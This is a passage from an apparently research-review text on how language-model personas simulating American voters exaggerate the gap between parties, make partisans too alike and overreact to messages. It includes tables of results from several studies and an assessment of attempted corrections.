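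Because people exaggerate the distance between parties, a model needs to be compared with both where partisans actually stand and where people think they stand. A model trained on what people write could learn their mistaken beliefs. If it placed Republicans at 5.13 on health insurance, it would be repeating a common and fairly mild misperception. GPT-3.5 placed them at 6.90, which is much more extreme than what people believe.

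### Representative traits

Jeoung and colleagues explain the exaggeration with a theory of human stereotypes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge a group by its representative traits, meaning traits that are much more common in the group than in a contrasting group:

representativeness = share of the group with the trait / share of the contrasting group with the trait

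A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common in that group than elsewhere, even if few members have it. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, more than five times the worldwide rate of less than 2%. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how common it is. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer is 4, the middle of the scale, but the most representative is 6, which Republicans choose 2.36 times as often as Democrats do. Someone who judges Republicans by their most representative answer will overestimate how much defence spending they support.

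The theory also implies that a stereotype contains a "kernel of truth", because it exaggerates a difference that exists. The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues expressed this as

predicted mean = (1 + γ) · own mean − γ · other mean

where γ measures the exaggeration. If γ is 0, the prediction is exactly right. Suppose that Republicans' real mean is 4.9, Democrats' is 2.9, and a model predicts 5.9 for Republicans. The prediction is 1 point too far out and the real gap is 2 points, so γ is 0.5. The formula confirms this, since 1.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 2.9 = 5.9. If the model exaggerates the Democrats' position by the same γ, it places them at 1.9, and the gap doubles from 2 to 4. In general, a γ that applies to both parties multiplies the gap by 1 + 2γ.

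Jeoung and colleagues also applied the formula to a 30-question questionnaire about moral values, covering harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The 919 respondents included 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans. The table gives the average γ for each model.

| | Ten ANES questions | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
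| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People's guesses | 0.44 | not available |

On the moral questionnaire, most models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, but were close to right on harm and purity. Llama 3 8B was the exception and understated Republican concern for authority, loyalty and purity.

### Problems with γ

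A single question can distort these averages because γ divides the error by the real gap between the parties, which can be tiny. On women's role in society, the gap is only 0.27 points. People's guesses put Republicans 0.9 points too far out, which gives a γ of 3.26. Without this question, the average γ for people's guesses falls from 0.44 to 0.13, while GPT-4's rises from 0.89 to 1.00. The difference between models and people is therefore larger than it appears in the table, at least for GPT-4.

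The published values of γ also cover only the Republican side. In a separate test of GPT-4 at several randomness settings, the model placed Republicans about 0.5 points too far right on average, but Democrats 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left. Most of its exaggeration was therefore on the Democratic side, which the published values omit.

For the same reason, a negative γ doesn't necessarily mean that a model understates the gap between the parties. On aid to Black Americans, Llama 2 has a γ of −0.85 because it placed Republicans at 4.00 instead of 5.09. But it shifted Democrats left by even more, so the gap grew from 1.29 to 2.00. On the rights of accused people, Llama 2 did understate the gap, placing both parties at 4. The average gap in the first table is easier to interpret than γ.

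The evidence that models exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that representativeness is the cause. Jeoung and colleagues estimated a further coefficient, ε, from

predicted mean − own mean = ε · (representativeness of the group's two most representative answers − 1)

and found it positive for most models. But the bracket is always positive if the parties differ at all, so ε is positive whenever a model places Republicans too far right. It would be positive whatever the cause of the error.

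A better test is whether the errors are larger when the most representative answer is far from the most common one. Jeoung and colleagues give two examples. On defence spending, where the two answers differ, the largest error among four models was 2.01 points. On the general liberal–conservative scale, where both answers are 6, it was 0.89. This fits the theory, but the liberal–conservative prompt also described every point on the scale in words (6 was "conservative"), while the defence prompt described only the ends. The models may have placed the parties more accurately because they could match them to these descriptions. Testing all ten questions with every point labelled would help separate the two explanations.

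### Voters, legislators or the platform

A serious objection to the whole comparison is that the survey asked supporters about "yourself", but the models placed "the Republican Party" or "the Democratic Party". A party can mean its voters, its legislators or its platform, and these have different positions. Legislators are usually further apart than voters, so a model that put the Republican Party at 6.9 on health insurance might be describing Republicans in Congress fairly well.

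Suppose a party's voters average 4.9 on some scale, its legislators average 6.2 and its platform scores 6.6. A model that answers 6.2 exaggerates the voters' position, matches the legislators' and understates the platform's.

The years also differ, because the survey answers come from a data file that covers 1948 to 2020 and the prompts named no year. If the parties moved apart over that period, a model that correctly described them as they are now would seem to exaggerate the distance between them.

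Comparing the models with people's guesses removes part of the problem, because people were asked the same question about "the party". GPT-3.5's average gap was 2.4 times the gap in people's guesses. However, people who don't know where a party stands may choose the middle of the scale or answer at random, and both bring the average guesses closer together. A model could show a larger gap because it places the parties more accurately. The guesses were also collected over several decades. Recent placements of the two parties by political scientists would be a better benchmark for what the models were asked.

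Models can also understate the distance between parties when the benchmark is the party manifesto. Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, compared model estimates with human coding of manifestos. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, report that the models' estimates were less extreme than the coders' at the ends of the scale. This doesn't contradict Jeoung and colleagues' results, since a model can place a party at a position more extreme than its voters' but less extreme than its manifesto's.

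Attia and Chudziak's own experiment suggests that models may have little information about the distances between parties. They asked seven models how much emphasis eight Japanese and South Korean parties put on ten issues in their manifestos. When comparing a country's four parties, the models correctly named the party that emphasized an issue most 58% of the time, while always guessing the same party would have been right 22% of the time. When rating a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right 22% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have been right 38% of the time.

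The models scored 96% when the prompt contained the correct levels, so they could use the scale but lacked the levels themselves. Attia and Chudziak suggest that this is because text about parties contains many comparisons and few measurements. This may not hold for the positions of American parties, because emphasis is not the same as position and journalists write far more about American parties. If it does hold, a model may have learned that Republicans are to the right of Democrats on health insurance, but not by how much.

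### Asking for a typical member

The ambiguity disappears if the prompt asks for a typical member of the party and the benchmark is what members say about themselves. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told one GPT-4o chatbot to answer as a typical Republican and another as a typical Democrat. They then gave both a questionnaire about environmentally friendly buying, with six items scored from 1 to 5. They scored each chatbot by averaging its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A sample of 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered the same items.

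| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.42 |
| Chatbots | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.49 |

The chatbots' positions were about three and a half times as far apart as the people's. In Jeoung and colleagues' terms, γ is about 1.5 for Republicans and 1.0 for Democrats. This is the best evidence that a model exaggerates the positions of party supporters, because the model could have been describing legislators or a platform only if it ignored the instruction. But the evidence covers only one topic, and Republicans who take online surveys may be more pro-environment than Republicans in general.

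The partisans also guessed how the other side would answer. The model was more accurate than Democrats were about Republicans: the Republican chatbot was off by 0.61 standard deviations, and Democrats' guesses by 1.49. But the same model was less accurate than Republicans were about Democrats, with the Democratic chatbot off by 0.56 and Republicans' guesses by 0.24.

After a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot for the other side, people's guesses were more accurate by 0.39 points on average, and Democrats' guesses improved most. An exaggerated simulation can still correct someone whose own picture is more distorted, but it would be a poor guide for a campaign that already has decent polling.

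### Caricature in generated text

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) made an early attempt to measure caricature in free text with *CoMPosT*, a method they applied to GPT-4. They define a caricature as a text that exaggerates what is distinctive about the persona at the expense of the topic. For example, a simulated conservative asked about health might talk mainly about being conservative.

The method compares three sets of generated texts. One set has both a persona and a topic, such as a conservative's forum comments on health. Another has only the topic, with the comments coming from "a person". The third has only the persona, with no topic given. If a classifier can't distinguish the conservative's comments on health from the generic person's, there is no caricature. If it can, Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts, and use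 embeddings to draw a line from one kind of language to the other. The exaggeration score is

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

where s, t and p are the average positions along this line of the simulated comments, the topic-only texts and the persona-only texts. A score of 0 means that the conservative writes about health as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that the comments are as full of conservative identity as if there had been no topic.

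Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, defined by politics, race, gender or age, using 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. The conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated in both forum comments and interview answers. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, and specific questions produced less. In the forum comments, the difference in caricature between uncontroversial and controversial topics was widest for the conservative and liberal personas. A researcher who tests partisan personas only on questions such as abortion could therefore miss much of the caricature.

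CoMPosT compares GPT-4's outputs only with each other. Real conservatives may also bring politics into a discussion of health, and the method can't show whether GPT-4 does so more than they do. A low score also doesn't prove that a persona is accurate. The persona of a woman had one of the lower scores, although its comments included stereotypes such as enthusiasm for a new vacuum cleaner.

### Comparing simulated users with the real ones

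Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, added the missing human benchmark. They had six models simulate 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 presidential election, replying to the same tweets those users had answered. In one condition, the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's name, profile and 30 past tweets. A classifier then labelled every real and simulated reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

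When given only a user's political leaning, most models were less partisan than the real Republican users, although the larger Gemini and Mistral models were not. When given the user's past tweets, most models became more partisan than the users. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users took the Republican side about 45% of the time when it was given only the leaning and 95% when it was given the past tweets. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

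The models' style also differed from that of real users. About 4% of the real tweets contained a hashtag, but some models used political hashtags such as #MAGA 10 to 15 times as often as people did. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

These results avoid the ambiguity of "the party", because each simulated reply has a real counterpart by the same person. But they measure how often someone takes a side, not how extreme the policies they support are. A user who supports a moderate Republican in every reply would get the highest possible score. The 30 tweets in the prompt also came from a collection about the election, so they may have made the users look more preoccupied with politics than they are. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a more general sample of tweets might have given different results.

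### How the persona prompt changes the distance

The wording of a persona can matter as much as the amount of detail. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned respondents to the 2020 ANES into personas on a simulated social network. The full personas, which included the respondent's party, their vote, and lists of the people and groups they loved or hated, formed a network almost completely divided by party. Removing those three kinds of statement, but keeping the respondent's ideology and main political concerns, raised links between the parties to nearly the level in real Twitter networks. Adding non-political interests to the full personas did not reduce the division.

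Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into prompts. A survey records people's opinions even on things they hardly care about. In a persona prompt, each answer becomes an instruction that the model follows all the time. If a woman once told an interviewer that she disliked the gun lobby, the model playing her acts on that dislike in every exchange.

Naming a party does not always lead to exaggeration. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, simulated a Pew survey in which partisans rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Among real people, ratings of a party by its supporters and its opponents differed by about 1.6 points. The difference was only 0.05 to 0.69 points when five open models without assistant training simulated the survey from short profiles that included party.

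GPT-4o, given much longer profiles, came closer, with differences of 1.26 in ratings of one party and 1.49 in ratings of the other. But its simulated partisans agreed with each other too much. Dividing each difference by its published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for people's.

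## Whether simulated voters differ from each other as real voters do

A simulation can place two parties the right distance apart and still make each party's supporters too similar to one another. Surveys are well suited to checking for this because they record thousands of people's answers to many questions. A researcher gives a model each respondent's profile, has it answer every question as that person, and compares the simulated answers with the real ones.

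### Early results with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer as respondents to the American National Election Studies. Each persona was a short first-person biography giving details such as race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3's average probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, while 40.4% of the respondents had voted for him. For Donald Trump, the simulated and actual figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The match was also close within most subgroups, and the researchers concluded that simulated samples could help develop hypotheses before anyone paid for a survey.

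GPT-3 predicted votes badly for only one group, independents who lean towards neither party. Their biographies contained no useful party label, which suggests that the label explained much of GPT-3's accuracy for other voters. A choice between two presidential candidates is about the easiest survey answer to predict from party. In another test, GPT-3's answers were related to other survey answers in nearly the same way as real people's answers, but the prompt supplied 11 of each respondent's real answers and GPT-3 added only the twelfth.

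Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 surveys. They asked ChatGPT to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each persona felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party. The average for every group fell within one standard deviation of the real average, and the order of the groups was mostly right. But when the researchers divided the personas by party and race, many averages were 10 to 20 points too extreme.

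The simulated partisans also varied too little. The difference between a partisan's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party had a standard deviation of 31.4 among real people and 16.1 among simulated ones. An error like this can lead researchers to recruit too few respondents. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. This takes 129 respondents according to the real data but only 16 according to the simulated data, because the simulated rise was larger and the simulated people were more alike.

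Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each personal characteristic related to each feeling. In 48% of cases, the simulated estimate differed significantly from the real one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. Between April and July 2023, OpenAI updated the model, and the same prompt began to give milder answers. A fitted line implies that a persona who had rated a group at 10 in April would rate it at about 27 in July, and one who had rated it at 90 would rate it at 87. Someone who had checked the simulation against a real survey in April would have had to check it again after the change.

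GPT-3 and ChatGPT are far weaker than current models, so neither study shows what simulations can do now. Comparing them is still useful because the GPT-3 study mainly measured whether personas vote as their party does, while the ChatGPT study measured how much personas within a party differ from each other.

### Thirty policy questions

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, reports a much broader test. Its results cover about 30 models, although the abstract gives the number as 18. The models answered 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed more than 17,000 Americans.

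The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched the real respondent's answer 72% of the time, and the worst matched it 60% of the time. Always giving the most popular answer to each question would have matched about 57% of the time (inferred from the published scores). The draft does not include the more demanding party-line baseline, so we can't tell whether the 72% reflects anything about individuals beyond their party.

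Shor and colleagues also compared the real and simulated shares of people supporting each policy. The middle columns of the table show the median error over the 30 questions, in percentage points. The last column shows the simulated distance between the parties divided by the real distance. Both distances are based on ideal points estimated from all the answers, with real and simulated respondents on the same scale.

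| Model | Answers correct | Error, everyone | Error, Democrats | Error, Republicans | Party gap, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 8.4 | 12.4 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 6.7 | 11.8 | 24.8 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71% | 6.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 9.7 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 6.5 | 9.6 | 27.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 12.7 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 1.6 |

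Gemma 2 has one of the smallest errors for the whole population and the widest gap between the parties. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equal in size, so overall support is 55%. A simulation with 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in favour gives 52.5%. A pollster who checked only the overall figure would find an error of 2.5 points, even though the simulation overstates support among Democrats by 15 points and understates it among Republicans by 20.

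Every model was less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. Every model also missed the overall result on at least one question by 27 points or more, so even a model with a small median error may be far off on a new question.

The wide gaps in the last column may reflect consistency across issues rather than extreme answers, since both move an ideal point away from the centre. Llama 3.1 8B may have a smaller gap than the others only because its answers are more erratic, which would move its personas towards the middle. It was the most accurate model on ideal points but among the less accurate on individual answers.

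Shor and colleagues regressed the real and simulated answers on the same characteristics to see which facts in the persona mattered. The simulated answers depended heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models used the other characteristics accurately. Bisbee and colleagues had similarly found that their personas were almost as accurate with only political facts in the prompt as with the full profile.

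This dependence on party should make simulations least accurate for people whose party and other characteristics predict different opinions, such as Black Republicans. Companies often promote simulated respondents as a way to reach such small groups. Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy is much worse for these groups, but their evidence is mixed and comes only from GPT-3.5. The model identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole, but its average error was smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for all Republicans (nearly 30). The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so its percentages for them have margins of error of up to 9 points, and their true majority view is uncertain on closely divided issues.

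The draft's other test of GPT-3.5 changed only the order of the facts in the prompt. The researchers simulated the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling the facts each time. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 points apart. Support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. These ranges exaggerate the usual effect, since the standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points. Some of the variation may also come from randomness in the model's answers. Running the same order 100 times would show how much. Still, a researcher normally runs one order and can't know whether it is typical.

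Simulated friendship networks can also be realistic overall while getting individuals' friends wrong. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had 100 personas based on survey respondents choose friends from among each other. The respondents had reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Llama 3.1 70B gave the personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other, each by more than a point. Two smaller models mainly gave everyone too few Republican friends. Even networks with nearly the same overall degree of political sorting could give the same persona quite different friends. The comparison is imperfect because the survey question includes family, whom people do not choose.

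### Why everyone gets the same answer

Simulated voters can differ from each other far less than real voters do, even when their personas include no party label. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, gave GPT-4.1 personas described only by race, age, sex and state, and asked how each would vote in the 2024 presidential election. Of 1,000 simulated Californians, 98.2% voted for Kamala Harris and none for Donald Trump. In the real election, Harris won 58.7% of California's votes and Trump 38.5%.

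The simulation predicted the right winner in eight of the nine states tested, but six of the nine were safe states, where the winner is easy to guess from past results. A campaign deciding where to spend money needs to know the margin, and the simulated margin for California was wrong by about 78 points.

One explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave the most likely answer for each persona separately. If every persona in a group is 60% likely to vote for Harris, this method has all of them vote for her.

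Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, formalise this idea. Suppose a share p of a group holds the majority view, and a model gives that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches a randomly chosen member is

chance of a match = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When a question has two possible answers, a model predicts individuals' answers most accurately by always giving the majority view. If 60% of a group holds that view, this model is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the view 60% of the time, matching the group's real division, is right only 52% of the time. Rewarding accurate predictions about individuals therefore penalises a model for representing the group faithfully. Li and colleagues put survey questions on abortion and immigration to GPT-4 and three Llama models, and found that the models severely underrepresented minority opinions within subgroups.

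The argument does not apply to every kind of training. A model's first training, on ordinary text, rewards it for assigning the right probability to each possible next word. The average reward in the example is then

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. At this stage, the best strategy is to reproduce the real division. The pressure towards a single answer must come later, from training that rewards good answers, or from a researcher who always takes the model's most probable answer. This fits the finding by Grief-Albert and colleagues that assistant training generally worsened models' answers as members of a group, and it would help to explain why models describe a group's range of opinion better than they act it out.

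The simulated elections also have a fault that giving the most likely answer cannot explain. Across the nine states, 75% of the Native American personas voted for third parties, which is far from the most common choice among real Native American voters, so the simulation misrepresented how this group votes. Every Black persona voted for Harris, whom 83% of real Black voters supported, but that error could come from repeating the most likely answer.

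Li and Yao also tested GPT-4.1 on 2,882 real survey respondents, again without telling it their party. It predicted 61.0% of their votes correctly. A standard logistic regression using the same characteristics reached 64.8%, but it had the advantage of being fitted to votes from the survey. Always predicting Harris would have been right 53% of the time.

### Four ratios to real voters

The same simulation can exaggerate the gap between parties, understate the variety within them and make voters' positions too consistent across issues. Bang and colleagues, whose split samples provided the human floor described earlier, measured these three errors separately. They built each persona from a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

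The test used three American surveys. In the first, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which the test used 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, crime and abortion. The third covered federal spending in five areas. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, simulated all three surveys. GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time of the test in October 2026, simulated only the first.

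Each figure in the table is the simulated value divided by the real one, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Party gap | Within-party standard deviation | Variance explained by party | Correlation across unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online workers | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 | 2.36 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.58 |
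| Gemma, online workers | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, online workers | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 | 4.65 |
| A second sample of real people | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 | 0.98–1.08 |

All the simulated figures fall well outside the range in the last row, so sampling error cannot explain them. Qwen's main fault is that its parties are too far apart, since the variety within them is not far below the real level. Gemma's parties are about as far apart as Qwen's, but its main fault is that voters within each party are much more alike.

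A ratio of 7.56 means that party explains 7.56 times as large a share of the variation among the personas as among the real respondents. The personas' share cannot exceed 100%, so the real respondents' share must be less than about 13% (100 / 7.56). If the two parties were equal in size and equally varied, the first three ratios for GPT-6.1 Sol would together imply a share of roughly 10% among real people and 77% among the personas. Party alone would then predict most of a persona's opinions but few of a real person's.

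GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme model on all four measures, and Bang and colleagues conclude that the problem does not lessen as models get larger. One model on one survey is weak evidence for that. The procedure also differed, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 14 questions in a single reply, while the researchers read the open models' answers one question at a time. Having earlier answers in context may make a model's later answers more consistent with them. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol each question separately would show how much of the difference comes from the format. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume that a stronger model produces more realistic voters.

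### Loosely connected opinions

The last column of the table concerns how a person's opinions fit together. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. Politicians and commentators tend to hold closely connected views, so their position on taxes is a good clue to their position on climate policy. Most voters form opinions issue by issue, and Converse found closely connected views mainly among people who follow politics closely.

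Bang and colleagues measured the average strength of the correlation between answers on different subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care. It was 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulations as among real people, so the simulated public resembled a population of political enthusiasts. Within a single subject, where real people's answers are already correlated, it was only 1.2 to 2.4 times as strong.

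A simulation that exaggerates the correlation between issues will greatly undercount voters whose views do not match one party's programme. Suppose two issues each divide the public in half, and the correlation between them is 0.15. About 42% of people then take the left-wing side on one issue and the right-wing side on the other. If a simulation multiplies the correlation by 4.65, to about 0.70, that share falls to 15%. A party using the simulation to look for opponents it could win over on a single issue would find about a third of the real number.

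Part of the difference might come from the surveys. Real people misread questions or hesitate between two neighbouring options, and such errors weaken the correlations in their answers. Christopher Achen and later researchers attributed some of the apparent instability of public opinion to these errors, so people's underlying views may be more strongly correlated than their answers. A simulation without such errors would then show higher correlations than a survey even if it represented everyone's views correctly.

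The difference in reliability can explain only a small part of GPT-6.1 Sol's result. Before any adjustment, its personas were about 1.38 times as reliable as real respondents when asked the same questions twice. That would raise the correlations by a factor of about 1.38, but the observed factor was 4.65.

Opinions that are only loosely connected to each other can still be stable. When the online workers answered again ten days later, the correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, so independents were at least as consistent. A realistic simulated voter therefore needs particular views that cut across party lines and stay the same from one day to the next. Bang and colleagues propose a correction that tries to supply such views directly.

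### How simulated voters respond to new information

People with the same opinion can also differ in how easily they change it. Wali and Tayyab found that balanced briefings made GPT-5.1's personas more hostile to the other party, and they ran the same test on four other models. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, as real voters did, but their hostility fell five to seven times as much, by 1.04 to 1.42 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The hostility of DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed.

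The simulated changes in hostility also followed the wrong pattern across groups. Among real voters, Republicans became less hostile by 0.37 points and Democrats by only 0.07. In GPT-5.1's simulation, both groups became more hostile by about the same amount, 0.41 and 0.37 points, and independents by even more. All five models' answers varied much less than real people's. Wali and Tayyab had switched off random sampling, which removes one source of variation, but the differences between real people are not mainly random.

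In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the policy briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in real voters after the policy briefings. Wali and Tayyab infer that policy content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, which seems right. But the experiment also implies that much of the apparent persuasion in Gemini's personas has nothing to do with the arguments, since just over half of their 1.36-point change also appeared after the unrelated articles. Anyone testing a campaign message on simulated voters should therefore include an irrelevant message for comparison.

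Other evidence also points to overreaction. In an experiment within the federal spending survey, some respondents read a news item, for example about crime, before saying how much the government should spend on that area. The item moved real people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In the simulations by Bang and colleagues, it moved the answers of Qwen's personas by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. However, items with larger effects on people generally had larger effects on Qwen's personas. Such a simulation might therefore help a campaign choose between two messages, but it would greatly overstate the effect of either.

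Uniformity may contribute to simulated voters' overreaction to arguments. In a real audience, some people have heard the argument before, some distrust the source and some are not paying attention, so the average effect is small. A persona made of a few demographic facts includes none of these differences, so an argument that moves one persona is likely to move most of the others.

### From voters to legislators

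These tests all concern ordinary voters, and there is good reason to expect different results for legislators. Legislators are among the people most engaged in politics, so on Converse's account their opinions on different issues should be closely connected. A persona that takes the party's side on every issue is therefore a fair imitation of a typical Republican in Congress, even though it is a poor one of a typical Republican voter.

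Party accounts for less than 13% of the variation among real people on the questions put to the online workers, whereas in recent roll-call voting, as Tausanovitch and Warshaw note, it can predict over 90%. Personas that follow their party as closely as GPT-6.1 Sol's did would be much too partisan to represent the electorate, though they might not be partisan enough to represent the House of Representatives.

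Legislators are also far better documented than voters. A voter persona built from six facts could describe thousands of people, and the model has no way to tell how they differ. When a prompt names a senator, the model can draw on years of speeches, votes and news reports in its training text. This may be one reason simulated members of the European Parliament varied almost as much within their parties as real members do.

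That advantage disappears for newly elected or little-known members, whose personas are close to voter personas, so the same flattening is likely. Legislators' votes are also consistent partly because of party discipline and the choice of what comes to a vote. Their views may be less consistent when they answer a questionnaire or speak on an issue their leaders ignore, and a simulation that applied the voting pattern there would make them too uniform. Researchers could test this by calculating the same four ratios for simulated legislators, once on roll-call votes and once on candidates' questionnaires.

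## Attempts to correct exaggeration and restore differences

Correcting one error in a simulation can make another worse. Moving two simulated parties closer together does not increase the variety of views within either, and adding variety can make each persona's answers less consistent. Researchers have tried to correct these errors by changing the prompt, the persona, the model and the final estimate.

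### Warnings and requests for reasons

People who notice that they are relying on a stereotype can often correct their judgement. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether language models can too. In one prompt, they explained how people overestimate traits that set a group apart, then asked the question. In another, they showed the model its first answer with the same explanation and asked it to revise that answer. In a third, they only asked for reasons.

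To measure the effect, they took the survey answer most representative of Republicans and calculated

κ = (share of the model's Republican answers / share of its Democratic answers) / share of real Republicans who choose it

A high κ means that the model treats an answer as typically Republican even though few real Republicans give it. The table shows averages over the ten election-survey questions. The average for real partisans' answers is 17.8.

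| Model | Plain question | Warning | Reasons | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Every prompt reduced κ by at least 40% in the four models that started above the human value. The other two models started below it, and two of the three prompts raised κ for Llama 3.

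These are large reductions for a few words of prompting, but κ can fall without the model placing either party correctly. Suppose a model places Republicans at 6 in 90% of its answers and Democrats there in 1%, a ratio of 90. If its answers become more scattered and the shares change to 60% and 3%, the ratio drops to 20, even if both averages stay the same. The prompts reduced one sign of exaggeration, but comparing the gap between the parties before and after would show whether they corrected extremity.

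### Telling the model that people differ

Bang and colleagues made that comparison for another kind of prompt. They reminded the model that real people often hold mixed views and told it to answer as a specific individual instead of a typical group member. The table shows the effect for the survey of online workers, with each figure divided by the real value.

| Model | Party gap, plain persona | Party gap, with reminder | Within-party spread, plain persona | Within-party spread, with reminder |
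|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.84 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 1.76 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 1.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The reminder reduced extremity but made the flattening worse with every model on every survey, probably because all the personas received the same sentence and moved towards the middle together. When asked whether an atheist should be allowed to teach, every Gemma persona gave the same answer. The correlations between unrelated issues, which the reminder was supposed to weaken, fell by no more than about 15%.

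### Why noise does not restore people

A simpler way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely answers more often. This makes the answers vary more without making the personas any more different from each other. Suppose a survey asks four Republicans the same question twice, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a simulation does the same with four identical personas at a high temperature. The Republicans may give different answers because they hold different views, and those differences would tend to persist the second time, while the personas' answers would differ only by chance.

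| | Real, first time | Real, ten days later | Simulated, first time | Simulated, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Olga | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Petra | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sam | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Each simulated survey has the right mean and spread. But the two sets of simulated answers are uncorrelated, so a campaign that picked Petra as a persuadable Republican would be relying on chance.

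Bang and colleagues found a milder version of this with Qwen. After they adjusted each method's answers to match real party totals, plain personas were 52% as reliable as real respondents. Raising the temperature lowered that to 34%, and reminders about mixed views lowered it to 42–44%. With three kinds of invented life story, reliability ranged from 33% to 59%. Across all these methods, 15–18% of answers crossed the scale's midpoint when the researchers asked again, about twice the human rate. A campaign that surveyed these personas before and after an advertisement would see many changed answers that the advertisement did not cause.

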